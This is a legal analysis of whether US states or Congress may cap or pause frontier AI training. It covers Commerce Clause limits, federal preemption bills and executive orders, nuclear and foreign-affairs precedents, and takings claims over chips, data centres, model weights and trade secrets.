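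Frazier and Gorsuch draw opposite conclusions from the principle that all states are equal. Frazier thinks a state as large as California shouldn't be able to use its market to govern people elsewhere. Gorsuch, writing for three justices, objected that judging a law by its effect on a big market would leave Californians with less power over local sales than voters in small states have. His reasoning supports the sales ban, but it gives much less support to another state's rule about training in Texas, because a state of any size would be regulating beyond its borders by enacting one.

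Perault and Ramaswamy add that AI developers lack the choices that pig farmers had. Their best example is a developer that publishes its weights, since it can't stop a Californian from downloading them or another company from selling a product built on them. If California held the original developer responsible, the developer could comply only by withholding the weights from everyone. Arnold & Porter also think a law is more vulnerable if it applies whenever someone uses a model in the state, even if the developer didn't offer it there. California could avoid much of this problem by punishing only those who knowingly sell the model, or access to it, to people in the state.

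Perault and Ramaswamy's other points fit a cap less well. They say companies can't pass on the cost of complying because many AI products are free. But the companies that train the largest models also charge subscribers and business customers, and Perault and Ramaswamy admit that a judge might see free access as just a preferred way of doing business. They also doubt that laws such as New York's RAISE Act, which makes developers publish safety protocols, do more than create paperwork. That objection is weaker against a cap, which forbids the training that its sponsors consider dangerous.

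### Blocking a sale and changing a run

*Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton*, a Harvard Law Review essay opposing President Trump's order to challenge state AI laws in court, replies to arguments of this kind. In *American Libraries Association v. Pataki* (1997), a federal judge struck down a New York law on sexual material online because publishers couldn't tell which readers were in New York, so one state's rule would have governed the whole internet. The essay argues that this reasoning is out of date because companies can now locate their users, switch features on and off, and adapt a service to each state's laws. It cites *Paxton*, a 2025 case on Texas's age-check law, in which the Supreme Court recognised how much the internet had changed since the 1990s.

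*Paxton* was a First Amendment case, so it doesn't decide what the Commerce Clause allows. The essay's point about technology still holds for a ban on sales. Pornhub blocked visitors from Texas in 2024 rather than check their ages, and leading AI companies already refuse service in some countries. The export order of June 2026 forced Anthropic to switch off two models for everyone, but that order depended on nationality, and a company can establish a customer's rough location much more easily than her citizenship.

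But knowing where a customer is doesn't help a developer comply with a cap on training. Once a model is trained, the developer can block Californians from using it or make it refuse certain requests from them, but it can't reduce the compute that went into the model for users in one state. The Harvard essay therefore supports a cap on local sales but offers little support for a cap on out-of-state training. It allows an exception where compliance is "genuinely infeasible", and it defends existing state AI laws partly by arguing that they don't regulate conduct wholly outside the state.

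### The proposed obstruction doctrine

Some critics want courts to adopt a stricter rule. In *The Obstruction Doctrine*, a paper for the libertarian Cato Institute, Frazier (2026) proposes that courts strike down state laws that close off national markets, divide a subject that needs one national rule, or impede a sustained federal project. He describes the doctrine as a name for something courts have long done, but it is not current law, and he acknowledges that it needs many more supporting cases.

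Frazier starts from *Buck v. Kuykendall* (1925), in which Washington State refused to let a man run buses between Seattle and Portland because it thought the route already had enough transport. The Supreme Court struck down the refusal because the state was preventing competition rather than making its roads safer. Frazier relies on *Southern Pacific v. Arizona* (1945) to argue that a national rule is needed. Arizona had limited trains to 14 passenger or 70 freight cars, although railways elsewhere often ran freight trains of more than 100. Railways had to break up long trains before crossing Arizona and reassemble them afterwards. The Court held that any limit on train length had to be national.

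On this theory, a state could hardly cap frontier training. Frazier thinks rules about who may develop leading models, and how, need to be national. He also argues that counties shouldn't be able to ban data centres the country needs, so even a cap on training inside the state would be in doubt. That would be a large change, because existing doctrine gives states the most freedom to regulate activity within their own territory.

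Frazier considers the objection that *Ross* has already weakened his doctrine, and replies that the Court never rejected the older cases on market access and uniformity. That is true, but the *Ross* majority described many of those cases as a separate line about trucks, trains and other means of interstate transport, and wrote that "Pigs are not trucks or trains." Frazier calls the internet and the power grid the modern equivalents of trucks and trains. This comparison is plausible for a law that blocks data travelling through a state. But a training run that stays in one data centre is more like a factory, and states have long regulated factories.

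### Recent rulings and pending lawsuits

The recent appeals decision most useful to challengers is *Association for Accessible Medicines v. Ellison* (2025). Minnesota had limited price increases on certain drugs that reached its residents, even when the manufacturer sold them to a wholesaler in another state. The Eighth Circuit held that Minnesota couldn't control the price of those out-of-state sales, and it rejected the state's argument that *Ross* had ended such challenges to nondiscriminatory laws.

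A developer would argue that a state is regulating earlier stages of the supply chain in the same way if it bans a training run because the developer has customers in the state. A court could distinguish the case because a compute limit doesn't set a price, and Arnold & Porter is unsure whether the reasoning extends beyond prices. A ban on sales would be safer because it applies to transactions inside the state.

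xAI's suit against Colorado, still undecided when the state replaced its 2024 law, raises the issue for AI directly. The company argued that the law regulated out-of-state actors and burdened interstate commerce, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. xAI's separate case over California's duty to disclose training data is less likely to help. IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* lists claims under the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments but none under the Commerce Clause.

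Congress could settle the question without waiting for the courts, because it may permit state laws that the dormant Commerce Clause would otherwise forbid. It did so for insurance in 1945, and the next year the Supreme Court let South Carolina keep a tax that fell only on out-of-state insurers. The federal law that Amodei wants could protect state caps in the same way, but only if it made that permission unmistakably clear.

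## Federal preemption of state caps

Congress could also forbid state caps, because Article VI of the Constitution makes valid federal law supreme over state law. No current federal statute displaces state AI laws in general or would stop a state from capping training. Several bills would change that, though their effect on a cap depends heavily on their wording.

### Why preemption needs a federal law

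Preemption is express when Congress states which state rules it is displacing. Field preemption applies when federal regulation of a subject is so thorough that courts infer Congress left the states no room. In *Arizona v. United States* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a state penalty for immigrants who failed to carry registration papers, because Congress had created a complete registration system. Conflict preemption applies when nobody can obey both laws, or when the state law is an obstacle to Congress's goals. A developer can obey a state cap by not training, so unless a federal law required it to train, a developer claiming conflict preemption would have to argue that the cap was an obstacle.

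Preemption requires a federal law, so a president's policy alone cannot preempt a state cap. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), President George W. Bush had directed state courts to give effect to an international ruling about Mexican prisoners. The Supreme Court held that his memorandum did not bind Texas, because neither Congress nor a treaty had given him the power to make it binding. In *Kansas v. Garcia* (2020), the Court added that the enforcement priorities of federal officials do not displace state law. An agency's regulation can displace state law, but only if Congress gave the agency power to issue it.

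### Attempts to override state AI laws

In 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. The Senate version tied the ban to money from a $42 billion broadband programme. On 1 July, the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1 (*Eliminating State Law "Obstruction" of National Artificial Intelligence Policy*, on Notice & Comment, a Yale law journal's blog).

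Acting without Congress, President Trump issued Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025, directing the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws. States whose laws the administration considered "onerous" would also lose access to some federal broadband funding, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

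The order cannot override a state cap. The task force can sue, but it needs a statute or a constitutional provision to sue under. The Notice & Comment post, which discusses a leaked draft of the order, doubts that the Justice Department can bring claims under the dormant Commerce Clause. Companies that lose money normally bring those claims, and the author thinks letting the executive do it would give the president power over commerce that belongs to Congress. The funding threat has a similar weakness. In *Artificial Authority*, Estrada (2025) objects to an earlier administration plan to penalise states through federal grants, because the Constitution gives Congress control of spending. A state could also refuse the money and keep its cap.

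On 1 July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission voted 2–0 to seek comments on a policy statement under which a law like Colorado's 2024 AI act would be "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". The privacy group EPIC replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law, Broadband Breakfast reports. A policy statement cannot preempt state law, because it only announces how an agency interprets the law. The commission's theory also would not fit a cap on training, because the commission polices unfair and deceptive business practices, and a limit on compute doesn't require a company to deceive anyone.

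Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, which set up the voluntary review of powerful models, adds little to developers' case for preemption. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order's text in the Federal Register, states that nothing in the section on that review authorises a mandatory licence for developing or releasing models. That sentence limits what officials can do under the order and does not affect what a state can do under its own constitution. A developer might argue that the federal government deliberately chose a voluntary system and that a mandatory state rule would frustrate that choice. A carmaker won with a similar argument in *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), but it relied on a safety regulation that Congress had authorised.

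The Justice Department has so far attacked state AI laws on grounds other than preemption. When it joined xAI's suit against Colorado in April 2026, its own complaint alleged an equal protection violation (National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026)). Harmeet Dhillon, head of the department's civil rights division, called it the department's first constitutional challenge in an AI case (Fox News' *Trump DOJ jumps into Musk xAI court battle*). In August, the department supported xAI against Minnesota with a statement of interest, which lets the government give its view without becoming a party (Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026)). Neither case has produced a ruling that federal law preempts a state AI law.

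### Nuclear moratoriums

States have previously stopped a technology that the federal government wanted to promote. In 1976, California barred new nuclear power plants until the federal government had approved a way to permanently dispose of their most radioactive waste. Two utilities sued. In *Pacific Gas & Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983), the Supreme Court held that federal law occupied the field of nuclear safety, so a state moratorium based on safety would be invalid. But states had kept their traditional power to decide whether they needed a power plant and could afford it. California claimed that the lack of a disposal method could make nuclear plants unpredictably expensive. The Court accepted this economic purpose without asking whether it was the real motive, and upheld the moratorium. The United States still has no permanent repository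 for the waste, which suggests that an open-ended pause can last for decades.

In *Virginia Uranium v. Warren* (2019), the Supreme Court upheld Virginia's ban on uranium mining 6–3. A company that wanted to mine the country's largest known deposit had argued that the state really feared radiation from milling the ore and storing the residue, which a federal commission regulates. Justice Gorsuch, in a lead opinion that only two other justices joined, reasoned that federal law covered milling but not mining on private land, and that judges should not investigate whether legislators had a forbidden motive. Justice Ginsburg and two others agreed that the ban was valid but thought the discussion of motives went further than the case required.

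California defended its moratorium on new nuclear plants in Pacific Gas & Electric (1983) on economic grounds, because federal law reserved the regulation of radiation safety to the federal government. A state that capped AI training today would not need that argument. No federal agency licenses training runs, so federal law does not occupy the field, and legislators could openly justify the cap by calling large models dangerous.

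The nuclear cases would matter if Congress took over AI safety, for example by creating the department in the Sanders–Casar bill. Under *Pacific Gas*, a state copy of that bill would then be vulnerable to preemption, because a ban on AI capable of destroying humanity could not pass as an economic measure. A state might instead justify a cap as a way to save electricity, but a training run of 10²⁵ operations on H100 chips uses only about as much electricity as 500 to 1,000 American homes use in a year. A state that allowed aluminium smelters but banned that run would struggle to justify the difference, although a court that simply accepted stated purposes might not require it to.

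Gorsuch's approach depends more on which activity Congress has regulated. If federal law covered only the release of models, a state could cap training even if it was worried about what happened after release, just as Virginia could ban mining because it feared milling. The state would lose that argument if federal law covered training itself. Gorsuch distinguished California's moratorium partly because it concerned the construction of nuclear plants, an activity much closer to the federal commission's own work.

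### Refusing data centres

A county that refuses to host a data centre has a stronger case than a state that caps training. Local governments have long controlled land use, and they can cite noise, water and electricity bills, the kind of reasons *Pacific Gas* protects. Under *Virginia Uranium*, the county could also argue that no federal law decides where data centres go. Even Executive Order 14365 directed the officials drafting federal legislation not to propose overriding state rules on data-centre infrastructure, apart from general permitting reforms.

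The elections of November 2026 gave local officials a reason to use this power. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. Democrats took six governorships from Republicans, and many candidates had promised to act on data centres.

If a county held a vote on a proposed data centre, some voters might reject it because they dislike the noise, others because they fear higher bills, and others because they want to stop superintelligence. A court following *Pacific Gas* would consider the reasons given in the measure and the official record. A court following Gorsuch would have even less reason than usual to look for a hidden motive, since thousands of people voted in private. The refusal would probably survive under either approach.

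A county's refusal to permit a data center would do much less than a training cap, because the developer could build in the next county and train a model of any size there. If the county allowed the data center but banned training runs above 10²⁵ operations inside it, a court would have to treat the ban as a local training cap. Congress could also take the siting decision away from local governments, as it has for interstate gas pipelines.

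### Competition and talks with China

A developer could also argue that a state cap interferes with foreign policy. In 1996, Massachusetts stopped its agencies from buying from most companies that did business in Burma. Congress passed its own sanctions three months later and let the president tighten or lift them. The Supreme Court struck down the Massachusetts law in *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000), reasoning that the president could not use the country's full economic pressure to bargain with Burma's rulers if one state would keep its sanctions whatever he agreed to.

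*American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003) went further, finding a state law preempted without a conflicting federal statute. California had required insurers to disclose European policies in effect between 1920 and 1945, to help Holocaust survivors and their families make claims. President Clinton had agreed with Germany to handle such claims through a German fund and a voluntary international commission. The Court held 5–4 that California's law interfered with the president's foreign policy.

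The developer would cite the opening of Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), which links American leadership in AI to national security and dominance. It could add that the federal government restricts chip sales to China, and that a California cap would slow American companies but not Chinese ones.

That is a reasonable objection to the policy, but neither precedent makes it a legal bar. *Crosby* depended on a statute that gave the president control over sanctions against one country. The export-control laws give him power over what leaves the United States, but not over how much computation a company uses at home. Massachusetts had also singled out a foreign government, whereas a training cap treats every developer alike. *Garamendi* depended on signed agreements, and the Court said in *Medellín* that its decisions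 on such agreements cover a narrow set of circumstances. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on advanced AI, but a dialogue has no terms for a state to violate.

The answer could change if the president were negotiating an actual agreement in which the United States would limit training runs and China would accept inspections. If California had already stopped its companies from training, China would have part of what it wanted without accepting inspections, and the president would have less to trade. The developer's argument would then be much closer to the one that won in *Crosby*.

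The Ninth Circuit, whose rulings bind federal courts in California, has gone further by striking down a state law without relying on an international agreement. In *Movsesian v. Victoria Versicherung* (2012), it rejected a California law that extended the time for insurance claims by victims of the Armenian genocide, because the judges thought the state was really taking a position on foreign affairs. A state cap justified as a way to end an arms race with China would risk the same result, so a legislature would be much safer relying on the danger to its own residents.

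### What a preemption clause would have to cover

The bills before Congress differ a good deal on preemption. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which would have preempted state laws on the development of AI models for three years, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). They later split up the draft. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that eleven bills carrying most of it cleared a House committee in July, but none had reached the floor by mid-September. The safety rules went into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which has a much narrower preemption clause, described in the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026). In November, Trahan proposed narrowing the clause again.

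| Proposal | State laws it would displace | Effect on a state training cap |
|---|---|---|
| Senate moratorium, 2025 | Laws regulating AI models, for ten years, in states that took new broadband money | Would probably block it in those states |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Laws on how developers build models, for three years | Would block it |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | New duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting | Would not expressly block it |
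| Trahan's revision, November 2026 | Laws less protective than the federal one | Would probably leave it in force |

The FRONTIER Act's list of preempted duties could make a strict state cap easier to defend in court than a more lenient one. A state could forbid every training run above 10²⁵ operations, because a ban is not a duty about transparency, audits or reporting. But if it let developers exceed the cap after an independent safety audit, the audit requirement would be preempted. The state could avoid this problem by having its own officials approve the runs, if a court accepted that this was different from third-party auditing.

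A developer could still argue that a state cap conflicts with *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026). The bill would let the commerce secretary suspend a frontier model's development if it presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a new finding. The developer could say that Congress had chosen short, specific orders over general bans. However, the bill's summary calls these orders the exclusive means for any *federal* actor to restrict a model on such grounds. A court would probably infer from this wording, and from the short list of preempted subjects, that Congress had left states free to go further.

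Trahan's revision would set what she calls "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the bill would stand. A cap seems more protective than a duty to write a safety plan. But Broadband Breakfast raises the question of who would decide which laws are more protective, and a company could argue that a state with a cap but no incident reporting protects people less in that respect. Lau and colleagues report that the revision may go ahead without Obernolte. Democrats will control both chambers from January, and nearly half of the country's attorneys general asked Congress in September not to preempt state laws (Steele, 2026, *AGs Push Congress To Regulate AI But Not Preempt State Laws*). A broad preemption clause like the one in the June draft therefore looks less likely than it did last summer.

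To block state caps, Congress would need to mention training in the statute. The 2025 Senate text covered laws that regulated AI models "entered into interstate commerce", and a state could argue that a model nobody has trained has not entered commerce. Congress also cannot order states not to legislate, under *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), in which the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that forbade states to authorise sports betting. It can regulate private companies, or give them a right that state law may not take away. A sentence such as "a developer may train a model of any size unless federal law forbids it" would both mention training and comply with *Murphy*.

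The harder drafting problem is the usual exception for "generally applicable" laws. The June draft would have spared such state laws, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, so that ordinary fraud and privacy laws still applied to AI companies. A cap that mentions AI would not qualify, so a state might instead ban any single computation above 10²⁵ operations, whatever its purpose. But Frontier, one of the world's fastest scientific supercomputers, would need to run continuously for nearly three months to reach that number. The ban would therefore affect almost nobody except AI developers, and a judge should recognize it as an AI law. A limit on the electricity that any large industrial site may draw would be more convincing because it would also apply to smelters and steelworks.

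A court order could raise the same issue without a new statute. *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (WLRN, 2026) reports that Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a state court on 28 September 2026 to stop OpenAI from developing new AI models without independent safeguards and approval. His underlying lawsuit accuses the company of hiding ChatGPT's dangers from the public. If a judge granted the order under ordinary consumer-protection or product-safety law, OpenAI would face a restriction very close to a training cap, and Florida would argue that the order came from a generally applicable law. The 2025 Senate text gave "a body of common law" as an example of such a law. To prevent this, Congress would have to bar orders that stop a training run while preserving claims for compensation.

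### States that limit their own power

Some states have moved to protect access to computing instead of capping it. Montana's Right to Compute Act, which Governor Greg Gianforte signed in April 2025, requires government restrictions on owning or using computing resources for lawful purposes to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling interest. This test is close to strict scrutiny and applies whether or not computing counts as speech. A Montana agency that tried to cap training under an older law would have to meet it.

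Montana's 2025 Right to Compute Act would not stop the state legislature from passing a cap. In *Fletcher v. Peck* (1810), the Supreme Court stated the general rule that one legislature cannot reduce the powers of the next. A later statute would therefore prevail over the Act even if it failed the Act's test. Courts are reluctant to find that a new law has repealed an old one by implication, so a careful drafter would state that the cap applies despite the Act.

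A company might have a stronger claim if Montana had promised by contract never to restrict its data centre. The Constitution forbids states to impair contracts, and in *Fletcher* the Court enforced a land grant that a later Georgia legislature had tried to cancel. But the Court has held since *Stone v. Mississippi* (1880) that a state cannot bargain away its power to protect public health and morals. In that case, Mississippi had overridden a lottery company's 25-year charter after about a year.

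Only an amendment to the state constitution would reliably bind later legislators in Montana. Two-thirds of the legislature could propose one, and the voters would have to approve it. If it passed, state courts could strike down a state cap, but a federal cap would still apply in Montana because Article VI of the U.S. Constitution puts federal statutes above state constitutions.

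## Whether a cap takes property that must be paid for

The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property for public use "without just compensation". An owner who wins a claim under this clause normally gets money, and the law stays in force. In *Knick v. Township of Scott* (2019), the Supreme Court said that courts have no reason to block a taking as long as the owner can obtain compensation afterwards. A developer claiming more than $10,000 from the federal government would sue in the Court of Federal Claims, which can order the Treasury to pay but generally can't suspend an Act of Congress. A developer seeking payment from a state would usually sue in that state's courts.

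A developer could therefore win its takings case against the Sanders–Casar bill and still be unable to train. Congress would then have to choose between paying to keep the cap and repealing it. If Congress repealed the cap, the government would still owe compensation for the time it had been in force, under *First English v. Los Angeles County* (1987). Courts normally award the market value of what the government took, which may be much less than the profits the owner hoped for.

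### What a developer owns

A developer stopped by a cap may own chips, a data centre, the weights of a half-trained model, trade secrets about training, and contracts for computing time or electricity, but it doesn't own the chance to train a larger model next year. In *College Savings Bank v. Florida Prepaid* (1999), the Supreme Court treated a business's assets as property, but not the activity of doing business.

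Contracts are property, but a law that makes one worthless doesn't necessarily take it. During the First World War, the government requisitioned a steel company's entire output. This ruined a contract under which another firm, Omnia, could have bought steel well below the market price. In *Omnia v. United States* (1923), the Court refused to compensate Omnia because the government had taken the steel and not the contract. A cloud company whose largest customer cancelled because of a cap would have the same difficulty getting compensation.

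### Raisins and union organisers

The government almost always has to pay when it takes possession of something, however good its reasons. To keep raisin prices up, the Department of Agriculture used to make growers hand over part of their crop, including 47 per cent of it in one year. Marvin and Laura Horne refused, and the department demanded about $680,000 from them. The Supreme Court ruled for the Hornes in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), holding that the government must pay for movable property it takes, just as it must for land. But the Court added that a limit on how many raisins a farmer may grow would be a different matter, even if it cost the farmer just as much.

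A training cap resembles a limit on growing raisins, because the chips stay with their owner. The result would change if the department took over a data centre to run its own safety tests. In 1943, the government took control of coal mines to prevent a strike, and in *United States v. Pewee Coal* (1951) the Court required the government to cover one company's losses.

Developers might also object to having the department's inspectors on their premises. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Court held that California had taken property by letting union organisers onto farms for three hours a day, 120 days a year. But it made an exception for health and safety inspections that the government requires in return for a permit. Safety inspections of a licensed training run would probably fit that exception.

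### Chips that lose all their value

A law can also take property by destroying its value. In 1986, David Lucas paid $975,000 for two beachfront lots in South Carolina. Two years later, the state banned building on them, and a trial court found that the ban had made them worthless. In *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), the Supreme Court held that the government must pay for such a total loss, unless the state's property or nuisance law already forbade the use.

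The *Lucas* rule may not apply to chips. The Court said that an owner of movable property ought to know that a new regulation might make it worthless, at least if its only economic use is to be sold or to make things for sale. In *Maryland Shall Issue v. Hogan* (2020), the Fourth Circuit relied on this distinction to reject a claim for payment by owners of bump stocks, devices that make a rifle fire faster, after Maryland banned them. Judges have disagreed on this point. *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* (Musser 2026, in Lawfare) describes how two First Circuit judges voted in *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002) to strike down a Massachusetts law that made tobacco companies reveal their formulas. One thought the law had wiped out the companies' trade secrets. The other would have limited the total-loss rule to land, but thought the law failed the test for partial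 losses.

Chips would seldom become worthless under a cap, because their owner could still use them to answer questions with existing models, train smaller ones or forecast the weather. An unfinished model is more likely to lose all its value. Suppose the pause begins halfway through a run, when the developer has already used 5 × 10²⁵ operations. The developer keeps the saved weights but may not train them further or release them. If the run had used less than 10²⁵ operations, the developer could stop there and sell a smaller model.

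### An invented data centre

For partial losses, courts use the test from *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978). The railway company that owned Grand Central Terminal wanted to build an office tower of more than 50 storeys above it, and the city's landmarks commission refused permission. The Supreme Court held that the city owed nothing, because the company could still run the station and earn a reasonable return. Courts applying *Penn Central* consider how much value the owner lost, whether the law upset reasonable expectations behind the investment, and the character of the government's action.

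Suppose a developer owns a data centre worth $10 billion. After Congress passes the cap, the site can still serve existing models, but its value falls to $6 billion, a loss of 40 per cent.

The owner would try to define the property more narrowly. Suppose half the money went on a training hall. The owner would count only the hall, which falls from $5 billion to $1 billion while the rest of the site keeps its value. The government might prefer to include two other data centres the same company owns, together worth $20 billion.

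| What the court treats as the property | Value before | Value after | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The training hall | $5 billion | $1 billion | 80% |
| The whole site | $10 billion | $6 billion | 40% |
| All three sites | $30 billion | $26 billion | 13% |

The middle row is the most likely. In *Penn Central*, the Court refused to treat the air above the station as a separate property, and a training hall that shares its land, power supply and cooling with the rest of the site seems no easier to separate. It would be odd to count data centres in different states as one property.

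A loss of 40 per cent is small by the standards of these cases. In *Hadacheck v. Sebastian* (1915), the Court ordered no payment when a Los Angeles ban on brickmaking in a residential area cut the value of one man's land by 92.5 per cent, from $800,000 to $60,000. In *Euclid v. Ambler Realty* (1926), it upheld a zoning law despite the owner's claim of a 75 per cent loss. Owners sometimes win, as in *Yancey v. United States* (1990), where turkey farmers received compensation for a 77 per cent loss after a quarantine against bird flu forced them to sell a healthy breeding flock for slaughter. But in 2011 the Federal Circuit, which hears appeals from the Court of Federal Claims, repeated the lower court's remark that it knew of no taking based on a loss of less than half.

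The other factors are unlikely to save the claim. A developer that built its data centre in 2022 could say that no American law had ever limited the size of a training run. One that builds now does so after a bill in Congress has proposed such a limit, though a bill that hasn't passed is weak notice. Musser calls the meaning of another factor, the character of the government's action, "often mysterious". Courts usually favour a law that prevents harm to the public over one that gives the government something to use, so this factor would help a government with good evidence of danger.

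### Beer, eagle feathers and gold

The Court has several times refused compensation to businesses whose main activity a legislature had banned. Peter Mugler owned a brewery in Kansas when the state prohibited alcohol in 1881. The property was worth $10,000 as a brewery and no more than $2,500 for any other purpose. In *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887), the Court held that a state does not take property by forbidding a use of it that the legislature has found harmful. *Lucas* later qualified this. Because a legislature can nearly always describe what it bans as harmful, the Court decided that such a description doesn't excuse a state from paying when a landowner loses all the value of the land. *Mugler* is still useful to a government defending a cap, because the brewer lost a larger share of his property's value than the hypothetical data centre would.

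*Andrus v. Allard* (1979) concerned movable goods. Federal law forbade the sale of eagle feathers, including those from birds killed before the law protected eagles. Dealers in Native American artefacts could no longer sell part of their stock, but they could keep it, give it away or charge people to see it. The Court found no taking and treated the loss of future profit as a weak basis for a claim. Under a cap, a developer that owned chips would keep more than the dealers did, since it could still sell the chips as well as use them.

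*United States v. Central Eureka Mining* (1958) is a closer match for the pause. In October 1942, the War Production Board ordered most American gold mines to close, hoping the miners would move to copper and other metals needed for the war. The mines stayed shut until the summer of 1945. The owners had done nothing wrong, and gold mining wasn't dangerous to the public. The Court still refused to compensate them, because the government had never occupied the mines or used their equipment. But the Court relied heavily on the fact that the country was at war. A government defending a cap in peacetime would need to persuade a court that the danger from AI justified comparable sacrifices.

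### Why the pause is riskier than the permanent ban

In the early 1980s, a planning agency stopped almost all new building on certain land around Lake Tahoe for 32 months while it worked out how to keep the lake clear. The landowners argued they had suffered a total loss for as long as the ban lasted. In *Tahoe-Sierra v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), the Supreme Court disagreed 6–3 and said courts should judge such pauses under *Penn Central*. The Court reasoned that land recovers its value as soon as the ban ends.

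Chips lose value during a pause, whereas the gold in Central Eureka's mine was still there in 1945. If a chip has a useful life of five years, a 32-month pause uses up more than half of it. An owner who had bought chips only for training, and couldn't find other work for them, would never get that time back. This seems the best argument for compensation during the pause, though its strength depends on how much the owner could earn from the chips by serving existing models.

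The majority in *Tahoe-Sierra* also wrote that a building ban of more than a year might deserve special scepticism. The Sanders–Casar pause has no end date, so a court would have trouble calling it temporary. A fixed twelve-month pause would reduce the compensation the government might owe and its difficulties under the First Amendment.

The bill's permanent ban on superintelligence would probably cost the Treasury less than the pause. Nobody is known to own a system that clearly fits the definition, and a company forbidden to build one loses an opportunity rather than an asset. This would change if the department read the definition broadly enough to include a model that a company had already trained, because the company would then hold weights it could neither use nor sell.

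### Deleting weights

Tom's Guide reports that the new department could order companies to disconnect potentially dangerous systems from the internet, modify them or make them inoperative. An order to delete a model's weights would go much further than an order to stop training. A company that had trained the model lawfully would lose a finished asset, which could be worth far more than the chip time used to train it.

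The government would cite *Miller v. Schoene* (1928). Virginia had ordered landowners to cut down red cedars because the trees carried a fungus that damaged nearby apple orchards. The Court held that the state could choose to save the apples without paying for the cedars' lost value, even though planting the cedars had been legal. In *United States v. Caltex* (1952), the Court also denied compensation to oil companies after the US Army blew up their Manila depots as Japanese troops approached.

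Both cases concerned a danger the officials could identify. If tests showed that a particular model could disable hospitals and that its owner could not secure it, a court would probably let the government order its deletion without compensation. If the department ordered the deletion of every model above 10²⁵ operations, many owners could argue that their models had been in public use for years without doing serious harm. They would have a stronger claim to compensation than anyone affected only by the pause. Congress could reduce the risk of having to pay by letting owners lock up the weights under supervision and apply later to use them, since the owners would then keep the asset, though they would still suffer a loss.

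### The forfeiture clause

Tom's Guide also reports that the government could seize intellectual property and other assets associated with violations of the Act. Seizure is the clearest kind of physical taking, but owners normally get no compensation for forfeited property because the government is enforcing a penalty, not acquiring something for public use. In *Bennis v. Michigan* (1996), the state seized a couple's jointly owned car after the husband used it to have sex with a prostitute. The Supreme Court held that the state owed the wife nothing for her share, even though she hadn't known what he was doing.

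On that reasoning, a company that trained a model illegally could not demand payment for its weights. If the chips belonged to somebody else, such as a cloud provider or a lender, *Bennis* would not protect that owner. But since 2000 federal law has given innocent owners a defence against most civil forfeitures, and Congress could make clear that the defence applies here.

The main constitutional limit on forfeiture is the Eighth Amendment's ban on excessive fines. In *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998), a traveller had failed to declare $357,144 in cash he was carrying out of the country. The money was lawfully his, and the trial judge ordered him to forfeit only $15,000 of it. The Supreme Court held that taking all of it would be grossly disproportionate to the offence. A developer could make the same argument if it exceeded the threshold by 1 per cent and lost a $10 billion data centre.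 The argument would be much weaker if the government took only the weights produced by the illegal run. The Court has never decided whether the ban on excessive fines protects companies, so a court might have to settle that question first.

### Trade secrets and California's disclosure law

A cap makes a developer's secret methods for training very large models less useful while it is in force, but it doesn't reveal them to competitors. A law that makes developers publish information is a greater threat to this property, because information stops being a trade secret once the public knows it.

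The leading case is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), about the data that chemical companies had to give the Environmental Protection Agency before they could sell a pesticide. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property under the Fifth Amendment. Whether the agency had taken Monsanto's secrets depended on when the company submitted them. The law promised confidentiality from 1972 to 1978, so the agency had to pay if it revealed data submitted in those years or used them to approve a rival's product. Congress then withdrew most of that promise, so Monsanto could not reasonably expect secrecy for data it submitted later and had no claim over them.

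xAI has tried to apply *Monsanto* to AI. California's AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers whose generative AI systems are available to Californians to publish a summary of their training data. The summary must cover twelve topics, including the datasets' sources and owners, their size, whether they contain copyrighted or personal material, and how the developer cleaned them. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, points out that the law asks only for "high-level" information and has no enforcement provision of its own, so the attorney general would probably have to use the state's general law on unfair competition.

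xAI sued on 29 December 2025. It claimed that the sources and sizes of its datasets, and its methods of cleaning them, were trade secrets, and that publishing them would reduce "the value of xAI's trade secrets to zero", in words from the complaint that SoylentNews quotes. If OpenAI found out that xAI was using an important dataset it lacked, xAI argued, OpenAI would almost certainly acquire it. The company described this both as a total loss and as interference with its investment. It also claimed that California was compelling it to speak and that the law was too vague.

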